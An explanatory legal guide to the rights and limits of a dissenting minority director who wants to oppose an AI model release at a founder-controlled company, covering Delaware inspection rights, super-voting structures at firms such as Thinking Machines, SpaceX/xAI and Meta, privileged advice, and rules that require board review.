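# What a dissenting minority director can do about a dangerous AI model release at a founder-controlled company

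## Who decides on a model release when a founder holds control

A corporation divides power among its stockholders, who own it, a board of directors, which oversees it, and officers such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. At many AI companies one person, usually a founder, holds enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Corporate lawyers call that person the controller. A minority director is a board member who cannot outvote the controller and the controller's allies, even with like-minded colleagues. A model release here means any step that makes an AI model available outside the company, whether through a product, an interface for developers or published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a minority director believes a planned release is dangerous, corporate law largely determines what the director can do about it. In the United States, that means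 the law of the state that chartered the company. Delaware matters most, because the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) governs most US companies with venture funding.

### What the board decides and what officers decide

Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, directors of a large company typically meet a few times a year and leave management to officers, whom they appoint, supervise and can usually replace. Under Section 142, the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution set the officers' titles and duties. Delaware courts still hold the board ultimately responsible, and the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes without a jury, collected several precedents to that effect in a case about the investment bank Moelis.

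Directors must vote on some decisions, mainly mergers, amendments to the certificate of incorporation (the charter) and issues of new shares. For mergers and charter amendments, section 141(c) generally stops the board from delegating the decision to a committee of directors. Under the statute, a model release is ordinary business, like a price change, so an officer with authority over products may release a model without a board vote unless the company's own rules require one.

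A minority director may therefore never get to vote on a release. The board's strongest influence over a release is indirect, through its power to instruct the chief executive or appoint a different one. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for three days before Altman returned. She later complained that the board had no transition plan, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). At a founder-controlled company, the founder can remove most of the directors who might try to replace the chief executive.

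### To whom directors owe their duties

Directors owe two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate with reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit, not their own. They owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, not to the public, a model's users or whichever investor put them on the board. Officers owe the same duties, as does a founder who sits on the board, however many votes the founder holds.

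In an ordinary corporation, a director can object on two grounds to releasing a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. Such an event would bring lawsuits, government action and the loss of customers, and directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even at a profit. A director who thinks the release would be good for stockholders but bad for everyone else has a much harder case.

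Delaware law also gives a founder some protection. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, which would include an internal safety evaluation that found the model fit for release. The special rules on controllers in section 144 concern conflicts of interest, and describe how a company can protect a deal in which the controller has a separate stake, for example through approval by directors with no interest in it. Misjudging a model's risk is not a conflict of interest, and a founder who pushes for an early release normally gains only as every other stockholder does. Section 144 will therefore seldom apply unless the release also favors, say, a second company that the founder owns.

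Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. Section 365 of the DGCL requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. A director of such a company may therefore oppose a release because it would harm outsiders, without having to show that it would also harm the company. But the status gives that director no extra vote, and a founder who weighs the same interests and favors release is also widely protected. In practice, then, the status only permits directors to give weight to harm to outsiders. Some other jurisdictions give directors of ordinary companies some of the same permission. Nevada lets them consider the community's interests, and the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires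 them to have regard to the business's effect on the community.

### Where founder control comes from

#### Shares with extra votes

Founders often hold a class of stock that carries more votes per share than the stock investors and employees receive. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each founder share carries 100 votes while every other share carries one, the founder has 1,000 of 1,090 votes, or about 92%. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes, holds *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, which is a majority as long as *s* is larger than 1 / (*k* + 1). That threshold is just over 9% of the stock at ten votes a share and about 1% at 100 votes, so the company can sell a great deal of ordinary stock before the founder loses the majority.

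Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* puts Mark Zuckerberg's ownership on October 1, 2026 at 13.4% and his voting power at about 60.6%. The formula gives 60.7%, which is close because nearly all of his stock is Class B and few other people hold Class B shares. Companies can also add more classes. Anthropic's filing for an initial public offering (IPO) creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

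#### The power to choose directors

Stockholders do not vote on product launches. A stockholder with a majority of the votes can still influence a model release through the board, by electing the directors and, under section 141(k), usually by removing them. Under section 141(d), a charter may also let one class of stock elect certain directors by itself.

A board can act before a controlling founder replaces its directors. Eldon Klaassen held nearly all the common stock of Allegro Development, and with it a majority of the company's votes, when the board dismissed him as chief executive. He then tried to remove two directors and fill the vacancies by written consent, which lets stockholders with enough votes act without a meeting. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), the court left the replacement chief executive in office. A founder whose power comes only from shares can therefore lose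 a board vote, at least until the founder changes the board.

#### Extra votes inside the boardroom

Section 141(d) also lets a charter give a particular director more than one vote. A founder with enough of these votes can win a board vote without replacing any directors.

The best-known example in AI is Thinking Machines Lab, the company that Murati founded after she left OpenAI. In spring 2025 the technology news outlet The Information described documents that potential investors had seen during a $2 billion funding round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under the terms in those documents, Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a five-person board, she would outvote the other four directors 5 to 4. Adding directors would not change this, because with *n* directors she would have *n* of the 2*n* − 1 votes, which is always a majority.

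According to a later article in The Information, this amounted to an effective veto over whether to accept an acquisition offer, dismiss executives or approve their pay. Lawyers told the outlet that such control was unprecedented. Investors interviewed for *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) disagreed about its merits. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had just seen a similar term in another deal, thought it solved a real problem, since investors gain board seats with each funding round until they outnumber the other directors. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every board vote "invalidates the core function of the board". For a dissenting director, Okike's description is accurate as far as votes go. The other directors can still ask questions and record objections, but they cannot decide anything that the founder opposes.

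On the statute's wording, the other four directors cannot block a decision by staying away, unless the charter or bylaws require more for a quorum, such as the presence of three individuals. The default quorum under section 141(b) is a majority of the total number of directors, which would be three of five. But under the last sentence of section 141(d), once a charter gives any director more or less than one vote, every reference in the statute to a majority of the directors means a majority of the directors' *votes*. The founder has five of the nine votes, so the founder alone is a quorum and can hold a valid meeting.

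Delaware's courts do not appear to have tested this reading. The closest case is a dispute between Applied Energetics and George Farley, who issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary while he was the only remaining director on a three-seat board. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do so because one director out of three was not a quorum. But Farley had a single ordinary vote, so the ruling does not settle what happens when one director holds most of the votes.

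Section 141(f) allows a board to act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically, however many votes the founder has as a director. A single director who refuses to consent can therefore force the founder to hold a meeting to get a formal board decision. Under section 141(d), the founder's extra votes also apply in committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, so a safety committee that includes the founder may be no more independent than the full board.

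### Who controls four AI companies

The table gives the position as of December 2026, so far as public information establishes it.

| Company | Controller | State law | Public or private | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, reportedly | Unconfirmed | Private | Press reports of deal terms |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Texas | Applied for a Nasdaq listing in June 2026 | Draft prospectus; press for the percentages |
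| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Delaware, as of early 2025 | Public | Press reports, some of them on company filings |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Private | No known public document on its votes |

The evidence on Thinking Machines needs the most caution. The Information saw terms that were still under negotiation, and the company declined to comment to Garfinkle, who also relayed a report that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. At least one term changed before the round closed. The documents showed a $10 billion valuation, but the final figure was $12 billion, according to *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Later funding rounds can also change founder control. Murati told an audience in 2026 that decision-making "should not hinge on one person", but Observer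 presents this as a reflection on her years at OpenAI, and it is not evidence that her own company has changed its charter. The company is plausibly incorporated in Delaware, as venture-funded companies usually are, but a director would need to read the charter itself, since section 141(d) requires extra board votes of this kind to appear there.

Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so SpaceX's board now oversees Grok as well as rockets and satellites. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, and Musk can also choose the remaining directors while he holds most of the combined vote. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* put his holdings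 before the offering at about 94% of the Class B shares and 85% of all votes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to the company that buyers of Class A stock would have little or no voice.

SpaceX protects its founder from removal more than most companies with two classes of stock do. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie this was uncommon, because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive and controllers rely on their ability to replace the board. If the charter works as the filing describes, SpaceX's directors could not dismiss their chief executive as Allegro's did. Texas law also let SpaceX bar suits by stockholders who together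 hold less than 3% of the stock, as Mint explains.

Meta had been incorporated in Delaware since 2004 when it discussed a move to Texas in early 2025, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Discusses Moving Incorporation To Texas*. A Meta director would have to check the current charter to see whether the company has moved since. In October 2026 the company announced a new class of non-voting stock, which lets it raise money for AI while Zuckerberg keeps his voting majority. He had told the board that he might leave California over a proposed wealth tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). A special committee of directors, to which the board had delegated the matter, proposed that his extra votes end on events such as his departure or death. He indicated that he would not support this, CNA reports. Holders of Class A stock did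 not vote on the stock plan because Zuckerberg can approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). The committee could negotiate with him but could not impose the limit on his extra votes.

Little is known about Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and became its chief executive in 2025. That makes him the obvious candidate to control the company, but a chief executive does not necessarily have voting control.

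### Kinds of minority director

An independent director has no job at the company and no significant financial tie to it or its managers. Stock exchanges normally require such directors to form a majority of a listed company's board, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which a single holder has more than half the votes for directors. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk adopted this status for SpaceX, which frees the company from the majority requirement and from having independent nominating and pay committees. Such a company may have few independent directors, and the controller's votes typically elect them. But they seldom depend on the founder for their livelihood.

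A designated director is chosen by a particular investor or by the holders of one class of stock. If the founder needs that investor's money for the next funding round, the director may get a hearing that an independent director would not. But the investor may also want the release to go ahead, because revenue raises the value of its stake. The director still owes duties to the whole corporation, so opposing a release may mean opposing the investor too.

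An employee director, often a co-founder or senior researcher, probably knows the most about the model and has the most to lose. The Hindustan Times reported that in January 2026 Murati dismissed Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer, two days after he and two colleagues challenged her over the direction of Thinking Machines. The company cited performance and conduct, while Zoph said it acted only after learning he would leave. A director who is fired as an employee does not automatically lose the board seat, because the DGCL treats officers and directors separately, but a charter or bylaw can make employment a qualification for the seat. US corporate statutes generally give employees no right to a director of their own. In Germany, employees of large companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, so a dissenting member there may hold a seat that the founder cannot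 take away by voting shares.

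## Getting the evidence: a director's right to company information

A director who suspects that a model is dangerous needs evidence, and the officers who hold most of it report to the founder. Under Delaware law, each director has a right to the same information as the other directors and may also inspect company records for a purpose related to their role as a director. Neither right depends on how many votes the director has, though both generally end when the director leaves the board.

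### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Even a board that can dismiss the chief executive may not be told about a major product launch. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit without stockholders, so no founder controlled the board through votes, and the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Yet Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, rejected her criticisms in The Economist and described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more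 than eight months.

According to the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

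Testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its nonprofit origins, shows the risk of relying on informal sources. In 2023, Sutskever, then both a director and the chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, much of it based on screenshots from Murati. In an October 2025 deposition, he acknowledged that he had believed some of her information without checking it with the other people involved.

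A formal request might have produced primary documents, but directors can only ask for what they know or suspect exists. At an AI company, it is therefore sensible to ask early for the release schedule and a list of the tests planned before each release. A director who has both will at least notice when a launch is coming or a test has been dropped from the list.

### Making the request

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives any director the right to examine the stock ledger, the list of stockholders, the company's books and records, "and other corporate records", for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. A stockholder has to make the demand under oath and give the company five business days to reply before suing. The statute does not impose those steps on a director, who can begin with an email to the general counsel or the corporate secretary. The email should still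 identify the documents, state the purpose and set a date for an answer, because a director who later goes to court must show that the company refused a demand.

A director worried about a release would mainly want the five kinds of record listed below. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to release them.

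| Record | What it may reveal | A suitably narrow request |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Whether the model reached a danger threshold in the framework | Full results for the version due for release, including tests left out of the summary |
| Red-team reports | Which safeguards failed, and how much effort it took | Each report as the testers delivered it, with management's response |
| Incident logs | Harmful or unexpected behavior in internal use or limited trials | Entries above a stated severity since a stated date |
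| Drafts of the safety documentation | Warnings that someone removed before publication | Versions sent to officers for approval, with comments on the risk findings |
| Legal advice | Whether the release might break a law or a contract | Advice given to the company or the board about this release |

The right covers only records that already exist. If nobody has tested whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, there is no result to inspect, and the director cannot use section 220(d) to order the test. Only the board or an officer can order it. But an inspection can establish that the test never took place, which may be reason enough to oppose the release.

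The requests in the table are narrow because Delaware's courts expect even a director to name specific records. In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), as summarized by the law firm Morris James, two founders who still sat on the company's board suspected the other directors of meeting without them. They asked for those directors' communications with one another and with officers. The court refused, holding that suspicion was not enough and that private messages do not become company records just because they are stored on the company's servers. The court let the founders see the business cases behind the annual budget, which the board had to approve, but not general correspondence about sales, marketing and operations.

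Under *Chammas*, a director who requests communications must have a proper purpose and must specifically identify records that affect the company's rights, duties or obligations. An evaluation report that officers will use to decide on a release probably meets that test, especially if a law or contract obliges the company to follow its framework. Chat messages in which researchers worry about the model are harder to obtain, but the court suggested that evidence of wrongdoing could entitle a director to ordinary business correspondence. A director who has reason to believe that staff reported a danger and an officer suppressed the report should therefore say so in the request.

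The stated purpose of the request should concern the company. A director might ask for records "to determine whether the planned release complies with the company's safety framework and whether officers have reported its risks accurately to the board", since checking both is part of a director's job of overseeing management. If the request mentions only the danger to the public, the company can reply that the director is pursuing a personal cause. That reply is weaker at a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider the people the company affects. At an ordinary corporation, the director can describe the same danger as a source of lawsuits and government action.

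### If the company refuses

A director whose request fails can sue in the Court of Chancery. At first, the director has to show only that he or she is a director, made a demand and was refused. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. In *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International* (Bouchard, 2019), the court applied the usual civil standard, under which the company has to show that an improper purpose is more likely than not.

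Schnatter founded the pizza chain and owned about 30% of its stock, but the other five directors could outvote him. In July 2018 Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur during a training call. The board asked him to step down as chairman, which he did, and then as a director, which he refused. The other five formed a special committee that ended two of his agreements with the company within three hours. Schnatter then demanded 17 categories of documents, saying he wanted to find out whether his colleagues had done their duty.

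The company replied that Schnatter really wanted to clear his name and gather material for a lawsuit he had since filed against the other directors. Bouchard accepted that he had a personal stake, but found that he also had legitimate concerns about how the board had handled the affair. The company had called no witnesses to prove otherwise. Bouchard also rejected its argument that a director must produce evidence of mismanagement before inspecting company records. This matters to a director worried about a release, who may have little more evidence than an unexplained delay in a safety report.

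By the time of the ruling, the two sides had settled their dispute over 13 of the 17 categories. For the other four, Schnatter obtained communications among the directors, the chief executive and the general counsel, including emails and texts on their personal accounts and phones. But the court narrowed his request from everything that mentioned him to messages about changing his relationship with the company. He also agreed not to use the documents to sue as a stockholder without the company's consent, though Bouchard noted that he could still use them to argue his case inside the company. For a director trying to stop a release, being able to use the documents this way may be the main benefit of winning.

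Companies have also defeated directors' demands for information. In *Schoon v. Troy* (2006), the director represented a stockholder that wanted to sell its shares, and he would receive a percentage of the price. According to *Kalisman v. Friedman* (Laster, 2013), the court found his purpose improper. In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services* (2016), a founder had shown he was willing to compete directly with the company, and he was extremely angry with its other two principals. According to Bouchard, the court held that the company had met its "rather substantial burden".

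Neither ruling depended on the director being in the minority or opposing management. The closest equivalents in AI would involve a director designated by an investor that is about to sell its stake, and a director preparing to join or fund a rival laboratory. Either director may sincerely fear the model, but the company can point to another use they would have for the evaluation results.

A company may also object that the director will leak the records. Laster relied on *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969) for the rule that this fear alone does not justify a refusal, because the company can sue a director who misuses information. He added that concrete evidence of planned misuse might justify one. A director's threat to send the red-team report to a newspaper would be such evidence.

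#### How long a suit takes

Section 220(d) lets the court decide summarily, without the full course of an ordinary lawsuit, but such cases still usually take months. Schnatter made his demand on July 18, 2018, and sued on July 26. The court held a one-day trial on October 1 and ruled on January 15, 2019, almost six months after the demand. An order on that timetable would come long after a release planned for the month following the demand.

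*Kalisman* went much faster, but there the director had sued to overturn a board vote and sought the documents as part of that suit, with a hearing on whether to block the deal only weeks away. He filed his motion on April 15, 2013, and Laster granted most of it two days later. A director might get a similarly quick ruling by challenging a defective board vote on a release. If an officer approved the release without a vote, there may be no board decision to challenge, and the slower inspection suit may be the only option.

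The inspection right is therefore most useful well before launch. A director who asks for results as each round of testing ends still has time to respond if the company refuses. The company also has less reason to fight a routine request than one that arrives the week before a launch.

### Equal information and the company's legal advice

A director does not always have to invoke section 220(d) to get information. In Delaware, management is not allowed to choose which directors to inform. If the founder sends a risk summary to three friendly directors, the fourth is entitled to it as well. In *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*, Laster, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, and Zeberkiewicz, a Delaware corporate lawyer, argue that overseeing a company requires access to information that management would prefer a director not to see, including on subjects that are not on the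 board's agenda. Officers who withhold information from the board may breach their fiduciary duties, as may directors who have it withheld from a colleague.

Equal access to information among directors is of limited use against a founder who is also the chief executive. The founder learns most things by running the company and may have sent the other directors nothing, leaving them equally uninformed. A director needs the inspection right to see what the founder has seen as chief executive.

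Both rights extend to the company's legal advice. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep its communications with a lawyer confidential, even in court, and the work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. But when a lawyer advises a Delaware company, the courts generally treat every director as a joint client, and one joint client cannot use the privilege against another. The defendants in *Kalisman* cited decisions under Nebraska law and federal common law that allowed a board majority to use the privilege against a director, but Laster held that these did not reflect Delaware law.

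Officers also cannot withhold legal advice from a director on their own authority. Bouchard decided this in 2020, in a dispute over messages between the management of The We Company, WeWork's parent, and the company's lawyers. A general counsel therefore cannot refuse a dissenting director's request just because the founder has forbidden disclosure. The refusal would have to rest on one of the recognized exceptions.

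Legal privilege protects communications rather than facts. If outside counsel commissions a red-team exercise, counsel's memo about it may be privileged, but the fact that the testers got past the safeguards is not. If the company claims privilege, a director can ask for the test results separately from the legal analysis.

### When a company may withhold legal advice

The usual list of exceptions comes from *Kalisman*. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of OTK Associates, the company's largest common stockholder, with about 13.9%. He also belonged to a special committee the board had set up in 2011 to consider the company's options. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate seven candidates for the board. The other directors then began working on a deal to transfer a Miami hotel and a subsidiary to companies linked to one of them. When Kalisman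 asked what was happening, he was told that nothing was under way.

On Friday, March 29, the company's lawyers told him the board would vote on the deal the next day. He received 462 pages of papers that day. On Saturday afternoon the special committee met and voted to form a subcommittee of all its members except him. Two and a half hours later the full board approved the deal over his objection. He sued on Monday, and the company claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice.

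Laster ordered the company and its law firms to hand over the material from before the vote. He recognized three situations in which a Delaware company may withhold privileged material from a director.

#### A prior agreement

Directors can agree in advance to limit their access to company information. A designated director may find such a term in the investment agreement that created the seat, and an AI company might propose one to a director with ties to a competitor. The courts have not settled how much access a director can give up, because directors need information to carry out duties that they cannot simply waive. Nobody claimed that Kalisman had signed such an agreement, so Laster left the question open. Anyone joining an AI company's board should check for such a term before accepting, because the founder may have little reason to remove it later.

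#### An openly formed special committee

A board may appoint a special committee that excludes a director if it acts openly and the director knows about it. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice confidential, at least as far as its work requires. Laster said it was not fully settled how much the committee must tell other directors, or whether it can keep the advice secret once its work is done.

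The exception can also work against a controller. In a 2018 dispute at the broadcaster CBS, a director affiliated with the controlling stockholder sought the other directors' legal communications. Giles reports in *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors’ Right to Access Corporation Information* that the court granted access to their exchanges with the company's lawyers but not to those between a special committee and its own counsel. A dissenting minority can use the exception this way only if the board agrees to appoint such a committee. A founder's allies are unlikely to agree, and are more likely to use a committee to exclude the dissenter.

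#### Adversity

Adversity exists once the director and the company are so openly in conflict that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers. Laster dated it from the meetings of March 30. Tension had probably begun earlier, when OTK announced its candidates, but Laster refused to use an earlier date because that would have rewarded the other directors for concealing their plans and misleading Kalisman.

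Even then, the company could withhold from Kalisman only legal advice that was given after the March 30 meeting and related to the matters in his lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a director in open conflict over one model should still receive legal advice about the company's other business, and earlier advice about the disputed release. The law firm McCarter & English similarly says that an exception to a director's access must typically exist before the company's lawyers produce the advice. If the exception is adversity, the director must also have notice of the conflict.

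No court has said exactly when a disagreement about a model makes a director adverse to the company. A skeptical question or a single vote against management should not be enough, because directors are supposed to disagree and ordinarily share the company's lawyers when they do. Suing the company over the release very probably would be enough, and a letter threatening to sue might be. A director who wants to know what the company's lawyers think of a release should therefore ask before sending such a letter.

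### Whether the 2025 amendments narrowed the right

In March 2025 Delaware rewrote much of section 220. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defined "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, including the charter, bylaws, board minutes, annual financial statements and material given to the board in connection with actions it took. Incident logs and red-team reports are covered only if the board received them in connection with such an action. Since officers can usually release a model without board action, most of what a worried director needs falls outside the definition. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the changes apply only to demands made after February 17, 2025.

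Whether this matters to a director depends on the phrase "and other corporate records". The same bill added it to section 220(d), after the reference to books and records, but not to the provision on what stockholders may inspect.

On the broad reading, the legislature used those words to preserve directors' existing rights. A phrase that comes after "books and records" must cover something more than the defined list, or it would have no effect. The new limits on what a court may order also apply only to suits brought by stockholders. Under the current Delaware Code, a stockholder who wants other specific records must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. A director has no such burden, and the company must still prove that the director's purpose is improper. The history of the amendments also supports the broad reading,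 since they responded to the growing cost of demands for emails, texts and other informal material, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL’s Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures* (2025).

The narrow reading relies on the bill leaving "other corporate records" undefined. Courts sometimes interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it. Here the phrase might cover only formal governance records, which would exclude researchers' messages and perhaps raw test data. The bill also removed wording that had let the court open "any and all books and records" to a director. A company could also cite *Chammas*, which excluded many communications even under the older and apparently wider text.

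The broad reading is stronger, because the narrow one makes the added words nearly redundant. Even the narrow reading would probably entitle a director to completed evaluation reports, since a company keeps these as a record of its own decisions. Access to informal messages is less certain. Schnatter obtained texts from personal phones because Bouchard treated them as "books and records", but they would now have to qualify as "other corporate records" instead.

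A director may also have a right that does not depend on the statute. Kalisman claimed access under both section 220(d) and the common law, which is law made by judges. The amended section preserves a court's power, independent of the statute, to order a company to produce its records, although that provision appears among the rules for stockholders.

No published ruling appears to address a director's demand under the new text. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* describes *Moran v. Unation*, decided in December 2025, in which the company's former chief executive and largest stockholder won by default because the company never appeared. Another Chancery opinion, which the law firm Reed Smith summarizes, also concerns stockholders. Until a court rules, a director can ask first for finished reports and board papers and list informal messages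 separately, so that a dispute over the messages need not delay the rest.

### Lawyers and technical experts

Few directors can judge an evaluation of a frontier model alone. For example, a test may show a low rate of dangerous answers because the model is safe or because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit them. A director may need a specialist to tell the difference and a lawyer to press the request for information.

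Delaware law has long let directors have help when they inspect records. Laster and Zeberkiewicz cite a 1944 ruling that a director need not examine the books in person. The court pointed out that some directors of Delaware companies could not read English and that one was blind, so an inspection without help would have been useless to them. An AI evaluator who explains test data to a director provides much the same kind of help.

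The company can object to a particular adviser. In *Henshaw* and the later *Holdgreiwe v. Nostalgia Network*, the court barred directors from using people who also worked for the company's opponents. Papa John's relied on both decisions when it tried to keep documents from Schnatter's lawyers, who were representing him in his suit against the other directors. Bouchard let the lawyers see the documents if they accepted the same limits on use as their client. He also did not require Schnatter to follow the board's confidentiality policy to get access, because a director already has a duty to protect the company's information and Schnatter had promised to comply.

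An outside expert owes the company no such duty unless the expert agrees to one. A director should therefore choose someone with no current work for a competing AI developer and have that person sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. If the company worries that the reports would reveal how to defeat its safeguards, the expert could read them on its premises. Offering these terms also makes it harder for the company to show that the director has an improper purpose. Section 220(d) does not require the company to pay the expert, so the director should expect to pay unless the board or an agreement provides otherwise.

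Bringing an adviser into a board meeting is more contentious. Laster and Zeberkiewicz found no clear Delaware decision on it. They argue that if an adviser may help a director understand old records, the adviser should also be able to help with a live presentation. They consider this argument especially strong when management's presentation is highly technical and the director wants an expert to question it. The objections are that every director might bring a lawyer and that the advisers might take over the discussion. A charter or bylaw may also bar outsiders from attending. As a compromise, the director could ask for the presentation several days early, go through it with the expert and bring written questions to the meeting.

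### California, Texas and Nevada

Many AI developers are based in California, where section 1602 of the Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy the company's records and documents of every kind. A director can exercise this right at any reasonable time, in person or through an agent or attorney, without stating a purpose. The right also covers the company's physical properties and its subsidiaries. By its terms, section 1602 applies to a company incorporated elsewhere if its principal executive office is in California or its board customarily meets there. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, fit that description.

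California courts have not treated the right as absolute. In *Havlicek v. Coast-to-Coast Analytical Services* (1995), an appeals court said that a judge could limit inspection by a director who intended to use the documents to harm the company unlawfully. In *Tritek Telecom v. Superior Court* (2009), the court denied a director access to privileged documents that the company had created while defending itself against his lawsuit. But in *Fowler v. Golden Pacific Bancorp* (2022), the court held that a director did not lose the inspection right merely because he was suing the company and might misuse what he found. In practice, California's limits resemble Delaware's. For a director, the main advantages of California law over Delaware's are its sweeping description of the records and the absence of any dispute about Senate Bill 21.

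A Delaware court would probably not apply section 1602 to a Delaware company. Under the internal-affairs rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders. In *JUUL Labs v. Grove* (2020), a stockholder of the San Francisco company demanded records under section 1601, California's equivalent provision for stockholders. The Court of Chancery held that inspection was an internal affair, so only Delaware law applied. The reasoning applies at least as well to directors, because Delaware treats their access to information as part of their duties to the company.

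*JUUL*, however, concerned a stockholder, and it does not bind California courts. In *Valtz v. Penta Investment* (1983), a California appeals court applied California's inspection law to a Delaware corporation at a stockholder's request. A California judge might therefore enforce section 1602, although the company could respond by suing in Delaware or invoking a charter provision that sends internal disputes to the Court of Chancery. A director of a California-based company loses little by citing both statutes in the request, but the request should also meet Delaware's requirements because the Delaware claim is more likely to survive.

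Texas law applies to SpaceX, the owner of Grok. Section 3.152 of the Texas Business Organizations Code lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's service. To get a court order, the director must prove that purpose, whereas in Delaware the company would have to disprove it. A SpaceX director should therefore explain in the request how the Grok records relate to the board's work, and keep proof of any refusal.

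Nevada's corporation statute gives certain stockholders inspection rights but appears to have no general provision for directors comparable to section 220(d). A director there would have to rely mainly on the common law and the company's bylaws, so it is more important to negotiate a written right to see safety records before joining the board.

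## Bringing the release before the board, and what a court will enforce

A director who has obtained the test results still has to get the board to discuss them. Officers can usually release a model without a board vote, so a release comes before the directors only if a company rule requires it or somebody raises it. Delaware law gives every director firm rights once the board is considering a question, but gives a lone director much less power to put a question on the agenda.

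### Rules that send a release to the board

A rule requiring board review could appear in any of several documents, which differ in how easily a founder with most of the stockholder votes could remove it.

| Where the rule appears | Whom it binds | What the founder would need to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Officers and staff, as company policy | A decision by whoever may amend the framework |
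| Board resolution | Officers | A board majority |
| Bylaws | Directors and officers | Usually just the founder's own stock votes |
| Charter | The whole company | A board vote and a stockholder vote |
| Investor agreement | The company, as a contract | The investor's consent |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody, legally | Nothing |

A frontier safety framework is the natural place for such a rule, but the rule's wording matters. A duty to inform the board of a release is weaker than a duty to obtain its approval. A rule that covers only models above a danger threshold is of little use if the officers who want the release also judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Because a framework is company policy, a court would not ordinarily enforce it at a director's request. The framework carries more weight where a statute requires the company to follow it. *White House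 Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state lawmaking on transparency plans and incident reports, and in Illinois on safety audits. If a release would breach such a law, the dissenter has a much better argument to put to the board, since directors may not knowingly have the company break the law.

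A board resolution needs only a majority at one meeting. The directors could bar anyone from releasing a model above a stated capability until the board approves, and officers would have to obey. The founder's allies may reject that rule but accept a milder one, such as a week's written notice to every director before each release. That would give a dissenting director enough time to ask for the evaluation results and look for another director who wants a meeting.

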